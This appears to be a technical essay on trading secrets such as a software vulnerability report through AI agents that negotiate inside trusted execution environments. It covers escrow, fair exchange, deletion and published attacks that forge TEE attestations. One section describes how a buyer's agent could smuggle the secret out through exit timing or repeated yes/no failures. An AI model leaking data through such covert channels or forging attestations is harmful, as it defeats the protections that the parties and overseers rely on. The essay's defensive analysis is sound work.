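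Verification may not be enough if disclosure can't be made conditional on the other side's commitments. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of two countries on the verge of war over some territory. One has a strong army and could avoid a war by letting inspectors see it, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point that the other country could then attack. So the strong country keeps the inspectors out, and if its rival thinks it unlikely enough that the country is strong, they fight. The strong country could safely let the inspectors in if the rival first committed to a settlement and to leaving the weak point alone. An investor is in a similar position if the documents that prove its valuation also contain its production plans.

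Requiring devices to match exactly is brittle, since a device would punish a partner whose program does the same thing but is written differently. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also construct programs that simulate one another and cooperate with any program that cooperates in return. Each program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, which keeps the simulations from going on forever. A cheater can exploit this slightly, gaining at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the highest payoff in the game, or about 2 percent of that payoff when ε is 1 percent.

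DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that one way to put this into practice is to place copies of the agents in a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out information that another agent has declined to disclose. This clearly resembles a deal program. But they say that neither human institutions nor AI systems of the time had as much transparency and commitment as the model requires.

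Later work loosens some of these requirements. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) argue that it may be impractical for agents to reveal their strategies or source code. They instead have each agent propose an action, and the proposals become binding only if every agent accepts the joint plan. A deal program that waits for two acceptances works in much the same way, so the agents don't have to read each other's code. This solves the problem of commitment but not that of hidden valuations. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) keep the code visible and have language models interpret it. Their method solved several simple coordination games and a foraging task on a grid, which are very different from a negotiation over money.

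The assumption about proof is the hardest to meet in a commercial deal. A program can check the digital signature on a rival's written offer or on a bank statement, but not whether the inventor has handed over every offer. An investor can also prepare a gloomy forecast just for the negotiation. The theorem doesn't determine which efficient outcome the parties will choose. Any price between the two valuations is efficient, so they still have to agree on how to split the gain before they submit their devices.

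### Secrets that the agent can't appraise

The argument so far depends on the investor's agent being able to recognize a good process. A TEE makes this easier than proofs of selected facts would, because it lets the agent see the whole process, but the agent must still be capable enough to evaluate it.

Suppose half of all convincing descriptions are of processes worth 0.8, the other half are of processes that don't work, and the agent can't tell them apart. The investor will pay at most 0.40. An inventor with a good process who could earn 0.16 alone will still sell, but for less than the 0.48 that a competent appraisal would bring. One who could earn 0.48 alone will refuse. If every inventor with a good process could earn that much alone, only worthless processes remain on offer, and an investor who understands this pays nothing. Schlegel and Sun describe the same effect in markets where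 sellers hide their information. Running the agent in trusted hardware doesn't prevent it if the agent can't judge whether an electrode process works.

Stephenson and colleagues allow for agents that make mistakes but assume the mistakes are no larger for complicated inventions than for simple ones. They acknowledge that the gains from trade could shrink substantially if this assumption is wrong.

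Some appraisals also must happen outside the TEE. The only convincing test of an electrode may be to build a battery and charge it a thousand times, and the technicians who do so will learn the process. In Schlegel and Sun's spy story, the KGB pays first, checks the list of agents while holding the defector in custody, and takes the amnesia pill only if it wants its money back. This works because everyone who checked the list can forget it, whereas the technicians can't forget the process. An independent laboratory could send the program a signed test report, but the parties would then have to trust the laboratory as well as the hardware.

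### After the deal

The inventor still knows the process after selling it. Assume, as before, that the investor would make 0.80 as the only user and 0.25 alongside one competitor. An investor who pays 0.48 loses 0.23 if the inventor then sells the process again. An investor who expects this will pay no more than 0.25. In Schlegel and Sun's example, the KGB insists that the defector take the pill too, so that nobody else can buy the list. The equivalent would work if a software agent had produced the secret inside the TEE and nobody had ever seen it. A human inventor needs to sign an exclusive license, and the investor needs a court to enforce it.

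Renegotiation is less of a threat if the deal is complete once the secret and the money have changed hands, because neither side has anything left to withhold. But many technology sales aren't complete at that point. If the plant can't start without a year of the inventor's help, the inventor can demand more money halfway through, much as the fishermen did in Alaska.

Parties who expect to deal with each other again have another reason to hold back. Schlegel and Sun imagine a pharmacist who sells to the same customer on two consecutive days. The customer would pay some amount between 0 and 1, but the pharmacist doesn't know how much. A pharmacist who remembers the first day will charge 0.3, then 0.6 if the customer bought and 0.3 again if not. Knowing this, a customer willing to pay 0.5 refuses the first offer. This pharmacist earns 0.45 on average. A pharmacist who forgets each customer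 overnight charges 0.5 both days and earns 0.50. Deleting the session has a similar but partial effect for an investor who may come back for a second invention, because the inventor still remembers the price.

| Problem | Does a TEE help? | Condition required |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of disclosed information | Yes | The hardware is secure and the secret is worth no more than the value ceiling |
| Underinvestment before a contract | Partly | For full investment, the parties fix a price rule before the work starts, can't reopen it, and tie it to a result that the program can measure |
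| Private valuations that nobody can verify | Not with the incentive to misreport | The ranges of valuations don't overlap, or an outsider pays a subsidy |
| Private valuations that the program can verify | Yes | Neither side can fake the facts, disclosure depends on the other side's commitment, and the parties agree on a split |
| Inability to appraise the secret | Partly | The buyer's agent can judge quality from data inside the TEE |
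| Resale or leaks after the deal | Rarely | A court enforces exclusivity and confidentiality, or the seller keeps no copy |
| Renegotiation after the deal | Partly | The exchange completes every obligation, or the program controls the remaining payments and can check performance |

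## Writing the program that exchanges the secret for payment

When fear of theft keeps two parties from trading, they need a program that carries out the exchange for them. A software vulnerability report is a better example of how such a program works than the battery electrode. Suppose a researcher has found a flaw in a company's file-server software that lets an outsider take over any machine running it. The company would like to buy the report and fix the flaw. The secret fits on a page, so anyone who reads it has all of it. But an agent can appraise it inside the TEE by trying the attack on a copy of the software, whereas testing an electrode may take months in a laboratory.

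Suppose the report is worth $500,000 to the company, and the researcher could get $100,000 for it elsewhere. The formula in *NDAI Agreements* then gives a price of $300,000.

### The steps of the sale

Bottazzi and Park reduce the deal program to a few lines of code, which run the negotiation and return a contract if there is a deal and nothing if there isn't. This gives the parties a binding agreement, but the report and the money still have to change hands. Stephenson and colleagues have their program release both when the agents accept, but they treat the release as a single step and don't explain how to carry it out. A program that fills this gap might look like this:

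```
require both parties' approval of this exact code
require the buyer's budget to be in escrow
report = receive_from(seller)
key = new_random_key()
send_to(buyer, encrypt(report, key))
result = run_agents(report, budget, time_limit)
wait_until(end_of_session)
if result.both_accept and result.price <= budget:
    send_to(seller, signed_claim(result.price, key))
else:
    announce("no deal")
erase(report, key, agents, conversation)
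```

Both sides begin by inspecting the code and checking that the attestation matches it. They need to be thorough because the session is secret and they can't review it afterwards. They should check that the agents have no network connection, that the report can leave by only one route, and what happens if someone runs the steps in the wrong order. Intel warns developers that the untrusted part of the machine controls the order in which a protected program's functions are called. A company that owned the machine might try to run the agents twice with different instructions, so the program has to keep track of its stage and reject any call that doesn't fit.

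The company then puts a budget of $400,000 in escrow, where it cannot withdraw the money. The escrow pays only on a claim signed by the deal program. If it receives no claim within two days, it returns the money to the company.

Next, the researcher encrypts the report so that only the program can open it, and uploads it. The attestation must cover the encryption key for this upload. Otherwise, the machine's owner could substitute its own key and read the report. The program encrypts the report again under a new random key and sends this copy to the company, which can't read it yet.

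The agents now have an hour to talk. The researcher's agent shows the report, and the company's agent tries the attack and offers $300,000. The researcher's agent checks that the offer matches the agreed split, and both agents accept. If either had exited, or the hour had run out, the program would have announced "no deal" and erased everything.

After the hour, the program sends the researcher a signed claim for $300,000 that contains the random key. The researcher submits it to the escrow, which pays the money and publishes the key in the same transaction. The company uses the key to open its copy of the report and gets the remaining $100,000 back. The program sends the claim to the researcher because the researcher already knows the secret and gains nothing from the key without submitting the claim. If the program sent the claim to the company instead, the company could read the key and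 throw the claim away.

### Why simultaneous exchange is hard

Without the escrow, the program would have to send the report to the company and a separate payment order to a bank. A TEE can't stop the machine's owner from unplugging the network cable, so a company that owns the machine can let the report through and block the payment order, and a researcher who owns it can do the opposite. If an independent cloud operator owns the machine, either party could bribe the operator to block one of the messages.

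In 1986, the computer scientist Richard Cleve proved a limit on how fairly two people can toss a coin by exchanging messages without a trusted third party. Whoever learns the result first can quit if they dislike it, leaving the other to toss a coin alone. In the simplest protocol, a cheater who wants heads and quits whenever the result is tails gets heads three-quarters of the time. More rounds of messages can shrink this bias, but Cleve showed that no fixed number removes it.

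Pass, Shi and Tramèr recount a related argument in *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors* that two people cannot fairly swap signatures on a contract through a fixed series of messages. Suppose such a series existed. The sender of the last message could withhold it, having already received the other person's signature, so fairness requires that the other person also have a signature by then. The last message is therefore unnecessary. The same reasoning removes the message before it, and so on, until the two have swapped signatures without communicating, which is impossible.

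Pass and colleagues show that Cleve's limit still applies to TEEs that have no trusted clock. If only one party has a TEE with a clock, some tasks become possible, including a fair coin toss, because the TEE can send the result to the other party before showing it to its owner. The owner can still cut the connection, but has to decide without knowing the result. General fair exchange is still impossible with only one such TEE.

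A fair exchange is possible if both parties have TEEs with clocks. The two TEEs compute the result but withhold it from their owners for a long time, say 2²⁰ seconds (about 12 days). They then take turns sending acknowledgments, and each TEE halves its waiting time whenever it receives one. If the company cuts the connection when its machine has 1,024 seconds left, the researcher's machine has at most 2,048 seconds left, so the company gets its result after about 17 minutes and the researcher after about 34 minutes at most.

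That is a reasonable standard of fairness for exchanging two pieces of information, but a payment order is worthless if the account is empty. Seventeen minutes is long enough for the company to move its money. The company therefore has to give up control of the budget before the talks begin.

### Escrow and payments that reveal a key

Cleve's limit no longer applies once there is a trusted party that neither side can cut off. A bank, a law firm or a smart contract on a blockchain could hold the escrow. The blockchain must eventually accept every valid transaction, and accepted transactions must be irreversible. In the vulnerability sale, if the claim reaches the blockchain in time, the researcher gets the money and the company gets the key. If it doesn't, the company gets a refund and can't read its copy. The machine's owner can still prevent the sale, but can't cause only one side to get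 what it was promised.

An early design, *Airtnt* (2018), used a smart contract to exchange payments for the results of computations in a TEE. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a more elaborate version in *A402* for software agents that buy services from one another. They were responding to x402, a standard for such payments that handled more than 100 million of them within seven months of its launch in May 2025. Under x402, a provider does the work before the payment is final but delivers the result only after the payment has gone through. A provider can therefore do the work without being paid, or a customer can pay without receiving the result. Those payments totaled $24 million, or about 24 cents each, so a cheated customer loses little, but a researcher selling a $300,000 report has far more at risk.

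In A402, the customer's side first locks the payment, which unlocks if the provider doesn't reply in time. The provider's TEE does the work and encrypts the result with a random number t. It also produces a "pre-signature", which becomes a valid signature on the payment only when someone adds t to it. The customer's side checks the pre-signature and approves the payment. The provider can then send t directly, or collect the money on the blockchain by publishing the completed signature, which also reveals t to the customer. In one common scheme, the completed signature is the pre-signature plus t, so the customer subtracts the pre-signature to get t and decrypts the result.

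The mathematics ensures that collecting the payment reveals t, but the customer relies on the TEE alone to ensure that the encrypted file contains the right result. Li and colleagues leave attacks on the hardware out of their analysis.

The vulnerability sale needs two further precautions. If the researcher submits the claim just before the two-day deadline, the company could read the key in the pending transaction and get its refund approved first. The researcher should therefore submit the claim early or not at all. The published key also lets anyone with the encrypted copy read the report, including the machine's owner, who relayed it, so the program should add a second layer of encryption that only the company can remove.

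The ledger also shows outsiders that the company has just paid a security researcher, which is a useful hint to attackers. A402 partly fixes this by pooling many customers' funds and settling their payments in one transaction that shows only the totals.

The program above sends the encrypted copy before the talks, so the company keeps it even if there is no deal. *Ekiden* (2018), a system for running smart contracts in TEEs, instead sends the encrypted output after the computation, waits for the recipient to confirm receipt, and releases the key once the ledger has recorded the transaction. In the vulnerability sale, that order would leave the company with nothing if the talks failed. But the company could also learn that its own agent considered the flaw worth buying, then cancel the deal by refusing to confirm receipt.

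Ekiden sends the key in a separate message after the ledger entry, which requires at least one working TEE. Publishing the key in the payment transaction removes this requirement. If the money and the asset are on different ledgers, one transaction can't cover both. *Stateless and Secure Delivery versus Payment across Blockchains* (2023) handles that case with a trusted decryption service, which brings back a third party that both sides must rely on.

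Kosba, Miller and colleagues point out in *Hawk* that a ledger can also compensate an honest party when the other side breaks off. The company might put down a deposit that it would lose if it sabotaged the session. This works only if the contract can identify the culprit. When a message from the machine fails to arrive, the contract can't tell whether the company, the researcher or the machine's owner blocked it.

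### What deletion requires

Stephenson and colleagues describe a failed session as "provably deleted", but the attestation shows only that the program contains an instruction to erase the report. Nobody can directly demonstrate that no copy exists, so the program must avoid creating copies.

Logs are the most obvious way the secret could leak. If the agents use a language model on an outside provider's servers, the provider receives the whole report, so the model has to run inside the TEE too. The program must also disable the error reports and memory dumps that ordinary software produces when it crashes.

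Backups are harder to avoid, because the machine's owner can record all network traffic, including the researcher's encrypted upload, and the company has its own encrypted copy. Erasing the report therefore means erasing every key that could decrypt these files. If the keys exist only in the TEE's memory and the program destroys them, someone who breaks into the hardware a year later will find nothing useful. The encryption must also remain secure for as long as the report has value, which may be a few years for a software flaw and decades for an industrial process.

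The machine's owner may also try to restore an earlier state of the program. Fortanix, which makes software for TEEs, explains in its documentation that a protected program has no permanent storage of its own. It can obtain a "sealing key" tied to the program and the processor, encrypt its data with that key, and store the result on an ordinary disk. Only the same program on the same processor can decrypt the file. But the program can't tell from the key whether the file is the latest version. If the program saved its progress halfway through the talks, the owner could copy the file, let the session end in "no deal", and then restart the program from the copy. The program would have the report again, and the company's agent could make another attempt.

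The simplest defense is never to save the report. If the power fails, the session is lost and the researcher has to upload the report again, which is a minor inconvenience in a one-hour negotiation. A negotiation lasting weeks may have to survive restarts. The program then needs a counter that the machine's owner can't turn back, such as one on a blockchain, so that it can reject old files.

### What leaks through the output

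The company writes the instructions for its own agent, so the researcher has to assume that the agent will try to smuggle information out. A leak matters only if the negotiation fails, because after a sale the company gets the report anyway. If it does fail, anything the company can observe may carry a message from the agent.

Suppose the software has 2,000 source files, and the company could easily find the flaw if it knew which file to look in. If the program announced "no deal" as soon as an agent exited, the company's agent could read the report, look up the file's number, and exit after that many seconds. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so a single failed session would be enough to identify the file. The program above prevents this by waiting until the end of the hour. It should also keep the company from seeing how hard the processor is working, which is difficult if the company owns the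 machine.

The program should also announce the same result, "no deal", however the talks fail. If it reported whether the company's agent exited or time ran out, the agent could answer a yes-or-no question in each session without the company paying. For example, it could exit if the flaw is in the first 1,000 files and stall if it isn't. Eleven failed sessions would identify the file.

The company can learn something even from the bare answer, because it knows what its agent was willing to accept. For example, it could tell the agent to buy only if the flaw is in the first 1,000 files. If the answer is "no deal" and the company is sure the researcher would have accepted its price, it can rule out those files. But if every file is equally likely to contain the flaw, the company has a 50 percent chance of buying the report at full price each time it tries to halve the list. It would need five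 "no deal" answers in a row, a 1 in 32 chance, to narrow the search to about 63 files without paying. Otherwise, it pays $300,000 and the researcher has lost nothing.

The researcher can limit this by refusing to upload the report more than two or three times. The program could also enforce the limit. Pass and colleagues prove that a TEE can run a program that keeps secret records between uses and stops answering when its allowance runs out. They also prove that software alone can't do this, even with a perfect method of hiding what the code contains. In practice, though, the machine's owner could reset the allowance by restoring an earlier state, so the program needs the same external counter as before. A counter for each buyer also won't detect a company that uses front companies to pose as several buyers.

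The program can't hide that the talks took place. A company that hears of a report on its file server has already learned that someone thinks the server has a serious flaw. The Manhattan Project example that Stephenson and colleagues use against cryptographic proofs therefore counts against their own proposal too. To reveal less, the researcher might offer "a flaw in one of your products" and name the product only inside the TEE.

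### Cryptographic alternatives and sealed glass

Several other techniques can protect a secret while someone examines it. Most of them replace trust in the hardware with trust in mathematics, but they take a lot of computing time.

| Technique | Use in the vulnerability sale | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The researcher proves that the attack works without revealing it | Much slower than a TEE, and whoever makes the proof must see all the private data |
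| Fully homomorphic encryption | The company runs tests on the encrypted report | Very slow, and the researcher has to decrypt the answers |
| Multiparty computation | Several computers run the agents jointly, and none sees the whole report | Heavy communication, and the participants may collude |
| Obfuscation | The company runs a program whose contents it can't read | No practical general method, and the company can rerun the program |
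| One-time program | The company runs one test, after which the program is useless | Practical versions need special hardware |
| Sealed-glass proof | The researcher's own TEE certifies that the attack works | The TEE can't keep the company's data secret from the researcher |

*Confidential Computing Proofs*, by Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues, compares TEEs with zero-knowledge proofs. Recent TEEs slow a computation by less than 10 percent, while producing a zero-knowledge proof takes several orders of magnitude longer than the computation itself. If the company's agent needs ten minutes to appraise the report, it would take at most 11 minutes in a TEE. A proof of the same appraisal would take about 69 days if it took 10,000 times as long. Both methods give results that are quick to check. A laptop verifies an attestation from an Intel or AMD processor in 13 to 27 milliseconds, and a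 compact proof of a large computation in about 100 milliseconds.

Zero-knowledge proofs fail more safely than TEEs. If a cosmic ray flips a bit during the computation, a TEE may sign a wrong result, but a faulty zero-knowledge proof won't pass verification. Some vulnerabilities are also simple enough to prove this way. The blogger dybilar describes a tool, Cheesecloth, that has made such proofs practical for real flaws, including Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL encryption library.

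Multiparty computation comes closest to the deal program, because both sides can contribute private data and the agents can examine the whole report. But it is subject to Cleve's limit, so it needs an escrow too. Stephenson and colleagues treat multiparty computation as a complement to TEEs, with several providers each holding a share of the secret. They consider obfuscation the strongest option in principle, because its guarantees would rest on mathematics, but say it is still largely theoretical.

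One-time programs prevent repeated queries because they run once and then destroy their secrets. Schlegel and Sun say that quantum mechanics makes them achievable in theory, but that practical versions require TEEs. The researcher could use such a program to sell the company a single test.

*Sealed-Glass Proofs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to prove and sell knowledge using a TEE that needs to keep only one secret, the key that signs attestations. The paper assumes that everything else inside the TEE leaks to the machine's owner, who can watch the computation as if through glass but can't alter it. This is a sensible assumption for hardware that keeps leaking secrets, because the manufacturer has to protect only one small component.

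In the vulnerability sale, the researcher would own the machine. The TEE would run the attack on a copy of the company's software, certify that it succeeded, and encrypt the report for the exchange. Any leaks would go to the researcher, who already knows the report. The company's agent could not negotiate on this machine, because the researcher would see the most it was willing to pay. But for a sale at a posted price, this setup is better than the full deal program, since a leak can't expose the report to the buyer.

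### Selected properties and adverse selection

Both sealed-glass and zero-knowledge proofs usually establish chosen facts about a secret. Stephenson and colleagues object that this exposes the buyer to adverse selection, like the buyer who expects a forklift and gets an elephant. The buyer would have to play "a complex version of 20 questions" to avoid an unpleasant surprise, and each answer would take computing time and might reveal something about the secret.

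The objection is weaker for a vulnerability than for the elephant. The company knows which facts matter to it: which versions are affected, whether the attacker needs a password, and how much control the attack gives. A proof that the attack takes over the current version without a password settles most of this. The researcher has little room to mislead by choosing which facts to prove, because the company can list the facts it wants proved.

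The main fact missing from that list is whether the company already knows about the flaw. If its engineers found the same bug last month, a working attack is worth almost nothing to it. Checking this requires comparing the report with the company's confidential list of unfixed bugs. A zero-knowledge proof is poorly suited to this, because one party would have to see both the report and the list. A TEE or multiparty computation can compare them without showing either side the other's data. Alternatively, the escrow could hold back part of the price until the company has had a chance to show that the bug was already on its list. The company would have to record a cryptographic fingerprint of the list before the sale so that it couldn't add the bug afterwards.

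The objection also wrongly assumes that a proof can cover only narrow properties. A general zero-knowledge proof can cover any computation, including "the company's appraisal agent read this entire report and valued it at $500,000". The company would learn only the valuation, even though its agent had read the whole report. The researcher would have to see the agent to run it, so the company should require the researcher to commit to the text of the report first. Otherwise the researcher could rewrite the report until the agent gave it a high valuation. The main obstacle is the computing power needed to prove such a long computation. Stephenson and colleagues are therefore right about the proofs that are practical for complicated inventions, but adverse selection isn't inherent to cryptographic proofs.

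## Checking that the hardware is genuine and physically protected

The deal program protects the vulnerability report only if it runs in a real TEE. The researcher can't see the machine, which may be in the company's own server room or a cloud provider's building, and has to decide from a signed file whether to upload a secret worth $500,000. The file identifies the program that is running, but not who can open the machine's case. Since autumn 2025, several research teams have shown that someone who can open the case may also be able to forge the file.

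### From the chip maker's key to the program

A verifier trusts an attestation because of a chain of signatures that starts with the chip maker, as Sakurai explains in *TEE Anchor* (2026). On an Intel server, the chain has these links:

1. Intel holds a root key and publishes a certificate that lets anyone check its signatures.
2. Intel certifies a key that belongs to one particular processor. The certificate includes an identifier unique to that processor.
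3. The processor's key signs an attestation key.
4. The attestation key signs a report on the running program, which Intel calls a quote.

The quote contains the program's measurement, the machine's security version, and a field for any data the program's developers want to include. On AMD servers, a security processor built into the chip signs each report, which includes the chip's identifier.

The measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the software. The researcher finds the expected hash by building the deal program from the source code that both sides approved and hashing the result. This works only if the same source code always produces an identical file, which ordinary software tools don't guarantee. BuilderNet (2025), a network that uses TEEs to assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain,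 publishes the expected measurements of a release and what is needed to rebuild an identical copy.

The open field connects the report to the conversation. The deal program creates a key pair inside the TEE and puts a fingerprint of the public key in the field, next to a random number that the researcher has just sent. The random number shows that the report is new. The researcher then encrypts the upload with the public key.

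### Isolation, code and custody

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* (2026), written at Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses TEEs, distinguishes three matters that it says most discussions confuse. Isolation concerns whether the processor keeps the operator out of the program's memory. Code concerns whether the program is the right one. Custody concerns who physically controls the machine and whether anyone can tamper with it. The chain of signatures is evidence about isolation and code, but an ordinary Intel or AMD report contains nothing about custody.

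For years this omission seemed harmless, because spying on the traffic between a server's processor and its memory required laboratory equipment. *Poster: TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work put the cost at around $170,000. One could therefore argue that a valid report was good evidence that nobody had tampered with the machine, wherever it was.

### Attacks by someone who can touch the machine

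Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disproved that in September 2025 with an attack called WireTap. They used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract a signing key from an Intel server with older memory in under 45 minutes. An attacker with such a key can sign reports for programs that aren't running in a TEE. The team used a forged report to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its users' data private, and the network sent them a master secret meant only for genuine TEEs.

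A month later, the same group published TEE.fail, an attack that works on the newer DDR5 memory in current servers. Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that passed Intel's checks as fully up to date. On an AMD server, they extracted a signing key from inside a protected virtual machine. They also presented an attestation from an NVIDIA graphics chip in a different computer as their own, and ran AI workloads with no protection while passing NVIDIA's check. This is a serious problem for a deal program, whose agents would probably run on such chips.

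Both attacks exploit a design choice in server processors, which encrypt memory so that the same data in the same place always looks the same. An observer can learn from the repetitions. An older Intel design for personal computers avoided this but could protect only 512 megabytes, while the server version can protect a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can change the memory encryption in existing chips.

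*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a device made from $159 of parts that someone can install in minutes. After that one visit, an attacker who controls the server's software can do everything else remotely. The device exploits a lack of freshness checks. The processor can check that data in memory decrypts properly but not that it is the latest version, just as the deal program can't check whether a saved file is current. On Intel's TDX, a technology that protects whole virtual machines, the team read a victim's memory. They also gave a rogue virtual machine the measurement of a legitimate one and got the processor to sign a report containing it. The attacker doesn't need to steal a key, so the chip maker can't stop the attack by cancelling stolen keys.

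Intel and AMD don't regard such attacks as flaws in their products. After WireTap and a similar attack called Battering RAM, Intel (2025) declined to issue a vulnerability number, because it had stated in 2021 that its server memory encryption offers only limited protection against physical attackers. Intel's statement *TEE.fail* (2025), on the attack of that name, leaves that position unchanged. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD also rules out a fix. De Meulemeester and colleagues told both companies about DDRop before publishing it. Intel had suggested a stronger memory setting as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. That setting stops DDRop from tampering with another customer's virtual machine, but an attacker can still forge the measurement of their own.

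For the vulnerability sale, these results rule out hosting the deal program in the company's server room. The company would have the physical access needed to forge a report, and the researcher couldn't tell it from a real one. The results also undermine sealed-glass proofs, in which the researcher owns the machine and only the signing key has to stay secret. WireTap and TEE.fail extract that key, so a dishonest researcher could certify an attack that doesn't work.

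### Attacks through the operator's software

A malicious operator can sometimes attack a server without opening its case. The Hacker News reported in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) that two attacks on AMD servers became public in the same week of November 2026. Both require control of the hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one server.

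*Mior* (2026), from a team at ETH Zurich, describes its attack as software-only. The attack requires control of the server's startup software and an add-on device such as a graphics card, which a cloud operator would normally have. The team could read and change the memory of a protected virtual machine in all 1,000 attempts, and could make a malicious virtual machine's attestation describe a harmless one. Skyfall, an attack from researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, breaks only secrecy. *SKYFALL* reports that the researchers used it to recover a disk-encryption key from a test machine, and that AMD assigned the flaw a vulnerability number.

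AMD holds that its technology should withstand a malicious hypervisor, so it repairs these flaws. In another case, *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) reported a software attack that always succeeded on two recent AMD processors. AMD accepted that the attack was in scope and issued an advisory. Schlüter and Shinde had told AMD about it in September 2025, almost a year before they presented the work at a conference. Insisting on the latest version therefore protects a verifier against flaws that the chip maker has fixed, but not against those it is still working on.

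The reported firmware version may also be false. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracts the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's older EPYC Milan chips. Someone with that secret can sign attestations as if the machine had newer firmware than it does.

The deal program's developers have to prevent some leaks themselves. After researchers showed that a malicious host could infer data from how a TDX virtual machine uses memory, Intel advised in *TDXRay* (2026) that software inside the TEE can prevent this by following its programming guidelines. A language model is much harder to write that way than a short encryption routine, because what the model reads from memory can depend on the text it is processing.

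### Connections that end at the wrong machine

The researcher can check the right machine and still send the secret to a different one. Many systems combine attestation with TLS, the protocol that encrypts ordinary web connections. *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (SC Media, 2026) summarizes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker can silently redirect such a connection to a compromised machine. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the redirection. Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast were among the affected products.

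Sakurai separates two versions of the problem. In a diversion, two machines run identical copies of a program, and the attacker redirects the client's connection from the intended machine to the other. In a relay, the attacker reuses details from a genuine TEE's session in its own session with the client, and reads both sessions. Sakurai is more optimistic than Sardar's team, arguing that if the attestation covers the server's own certificate, a relay works only with a private key stolen from the TEE, which would take a physical attack. Proof that the machine is in a secure building would then deal with both versions. Sakurai assumes that the program has no bugs that leak its keys, and sets aside unknown hardware flaws.

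The deal program can reduce the danger by having the researcher encrypt the vulnerability report with the key from the attestation, so that if the upload is diverted, the wrong machine can't open it. But this doesn't help a researcher who has accepted the wrong machine's attestation. Two machines running the same program have the same measurement, so only evidence about custody can show that one of them is in the company's basement.

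| Attack | Access needed | What the attacker gains | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (Intel) | Physical access and control of the server's software | Secrets and forged attestations | Intel considers it out of scope |
| TEE.fail (Intel and AMD) | Physical access and control of the server's software | Secrets, and forged attestations on Intel | Both consider it out of scope |
| DDRop (Intel and AMD) | One brief visit, then control of the server's software | Interference with memory, and on Intel also secrets and forged attestations | The team told both in advance, and both already excluded physical attacks |
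| Mior (AMD) | Control of the hypervisor and startup software, and an add-on device | Secrets, altered memory and forged attestations | Firmware dated August 2026, with a further update planned for December |
| Skyfall (AMD) | Control of the hypervisor | Secrets | Processor update dated August 2026, with a further update planned for November |
| Diverted connections | Control of the network route and a compromised machine | Data meant for the genuine TEE | A high-severity vulnerability number, and work on a more secure standard |

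### What guards and patches can prevent

All of these results come from research. To use TEE.fail on a rented cloud server, a thief would have to get equipment past the data center's security, attach it to a running machine and retrieve the data. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Google's data centers have armed guards, biometric locks, constant surveillance and six layers of physical access control, and that Amazon and Microsoft run comparable sites. So many people would have to take part in the theft or ignore it that one of them might well report it. The provider also has far more to lose than a single customer's secret is worth, because customers would leave if they learned it had stolen from one of them.

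When TEE.fail became public in October 2025, The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used it outside research. That is only mildly reassuring, because victims of attacks like these would not necessarily notice. A system hit by DDRop's memory-reading attack keeps running with its attestation unchanged, and someone who has copied a signing key can use it on a different computer.

De Meulemeester and colleagues list the people who might get past the guards: technicians and contractors with access to the racks, anyone who handles the hardware before it arrives, and governments that can compel access. The Ritual writer worries most about governments. US authorities issued over 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which demand records and usually forbid the recipient to disclose the demand. Most of these letters have nothing to do with servers, and the writer admits that the part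 of the argument about chip makers handing over the keys of individual processors is speculative. For a bug in file-server software, a large data center's protection is probably adequate against an ordinary company, but less so against an intelligence agency that wants the bug.

Running the same program with several providers doesn't solve this. With five operators, one honest operator is enough to expose a false result, but the secret could leak from any of the five. The researcher should therefore prefer one well-chosen host, unless the parties can split the secret through multiparty computation.

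Patches deal with many of the software flaws if operators install them. In August 2026, Flashbots, which runs services on Intel's TDX, reviewed four newly announced TDX problems. *TDX Security Update 2026.08.11* (2026) reports that two concerned software Flashbots didn't use, and that the affected systems were already protected against the other two before the announcement. Flashbots still planned to patch the host machines that run BuilderNet. Chip makers also occasionally release protections against attacks they consider out of scope. *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* shows that AMD did this for one physical attack.

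But there is a lot to patch. Kovacs reported in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (2026) that Intel and AMD announced more than 200 vulnerabilities on one day in November, including critical ones in Intel's TDX software, and that some had no fix yet. Updates also take time to reach customers. AMD planned to give server makers its further update for Mior in December, weeks after the attack became public, and customers then have to get it from them.

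A verifier can at least refuse machines that are behind on updates. For an earlier flaw, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the lowest version number to accept in an attestation from each processor family. The verifier's own software needs updates too. Intel (2026) announced in August that the library people use to check its quotes had a flaw that could make it leave out details they need to judge a machine's security.

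### Proving who has the machine

After WireTap, Intel advised that people who rely on a machine should understand how well it is physically protected. The simplest way for them to learn this is from a statement signed by the machine's owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a platform ownership endorsement as a signed statement that a specific Intel machine belongs to a named owner. The verifier compares the machine's identifier in the endorsement with the one in the attestation.

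This also catches many forgeries. Suppose the company signs a false report with a key it extracted from a server in its basement. Intel's certificate connects that key to the basement server's processor, which no cloud provider has endorsed, so the identifiers don't match. The forgery succeeds only if the key comes from a machine that the provider has endorsed.

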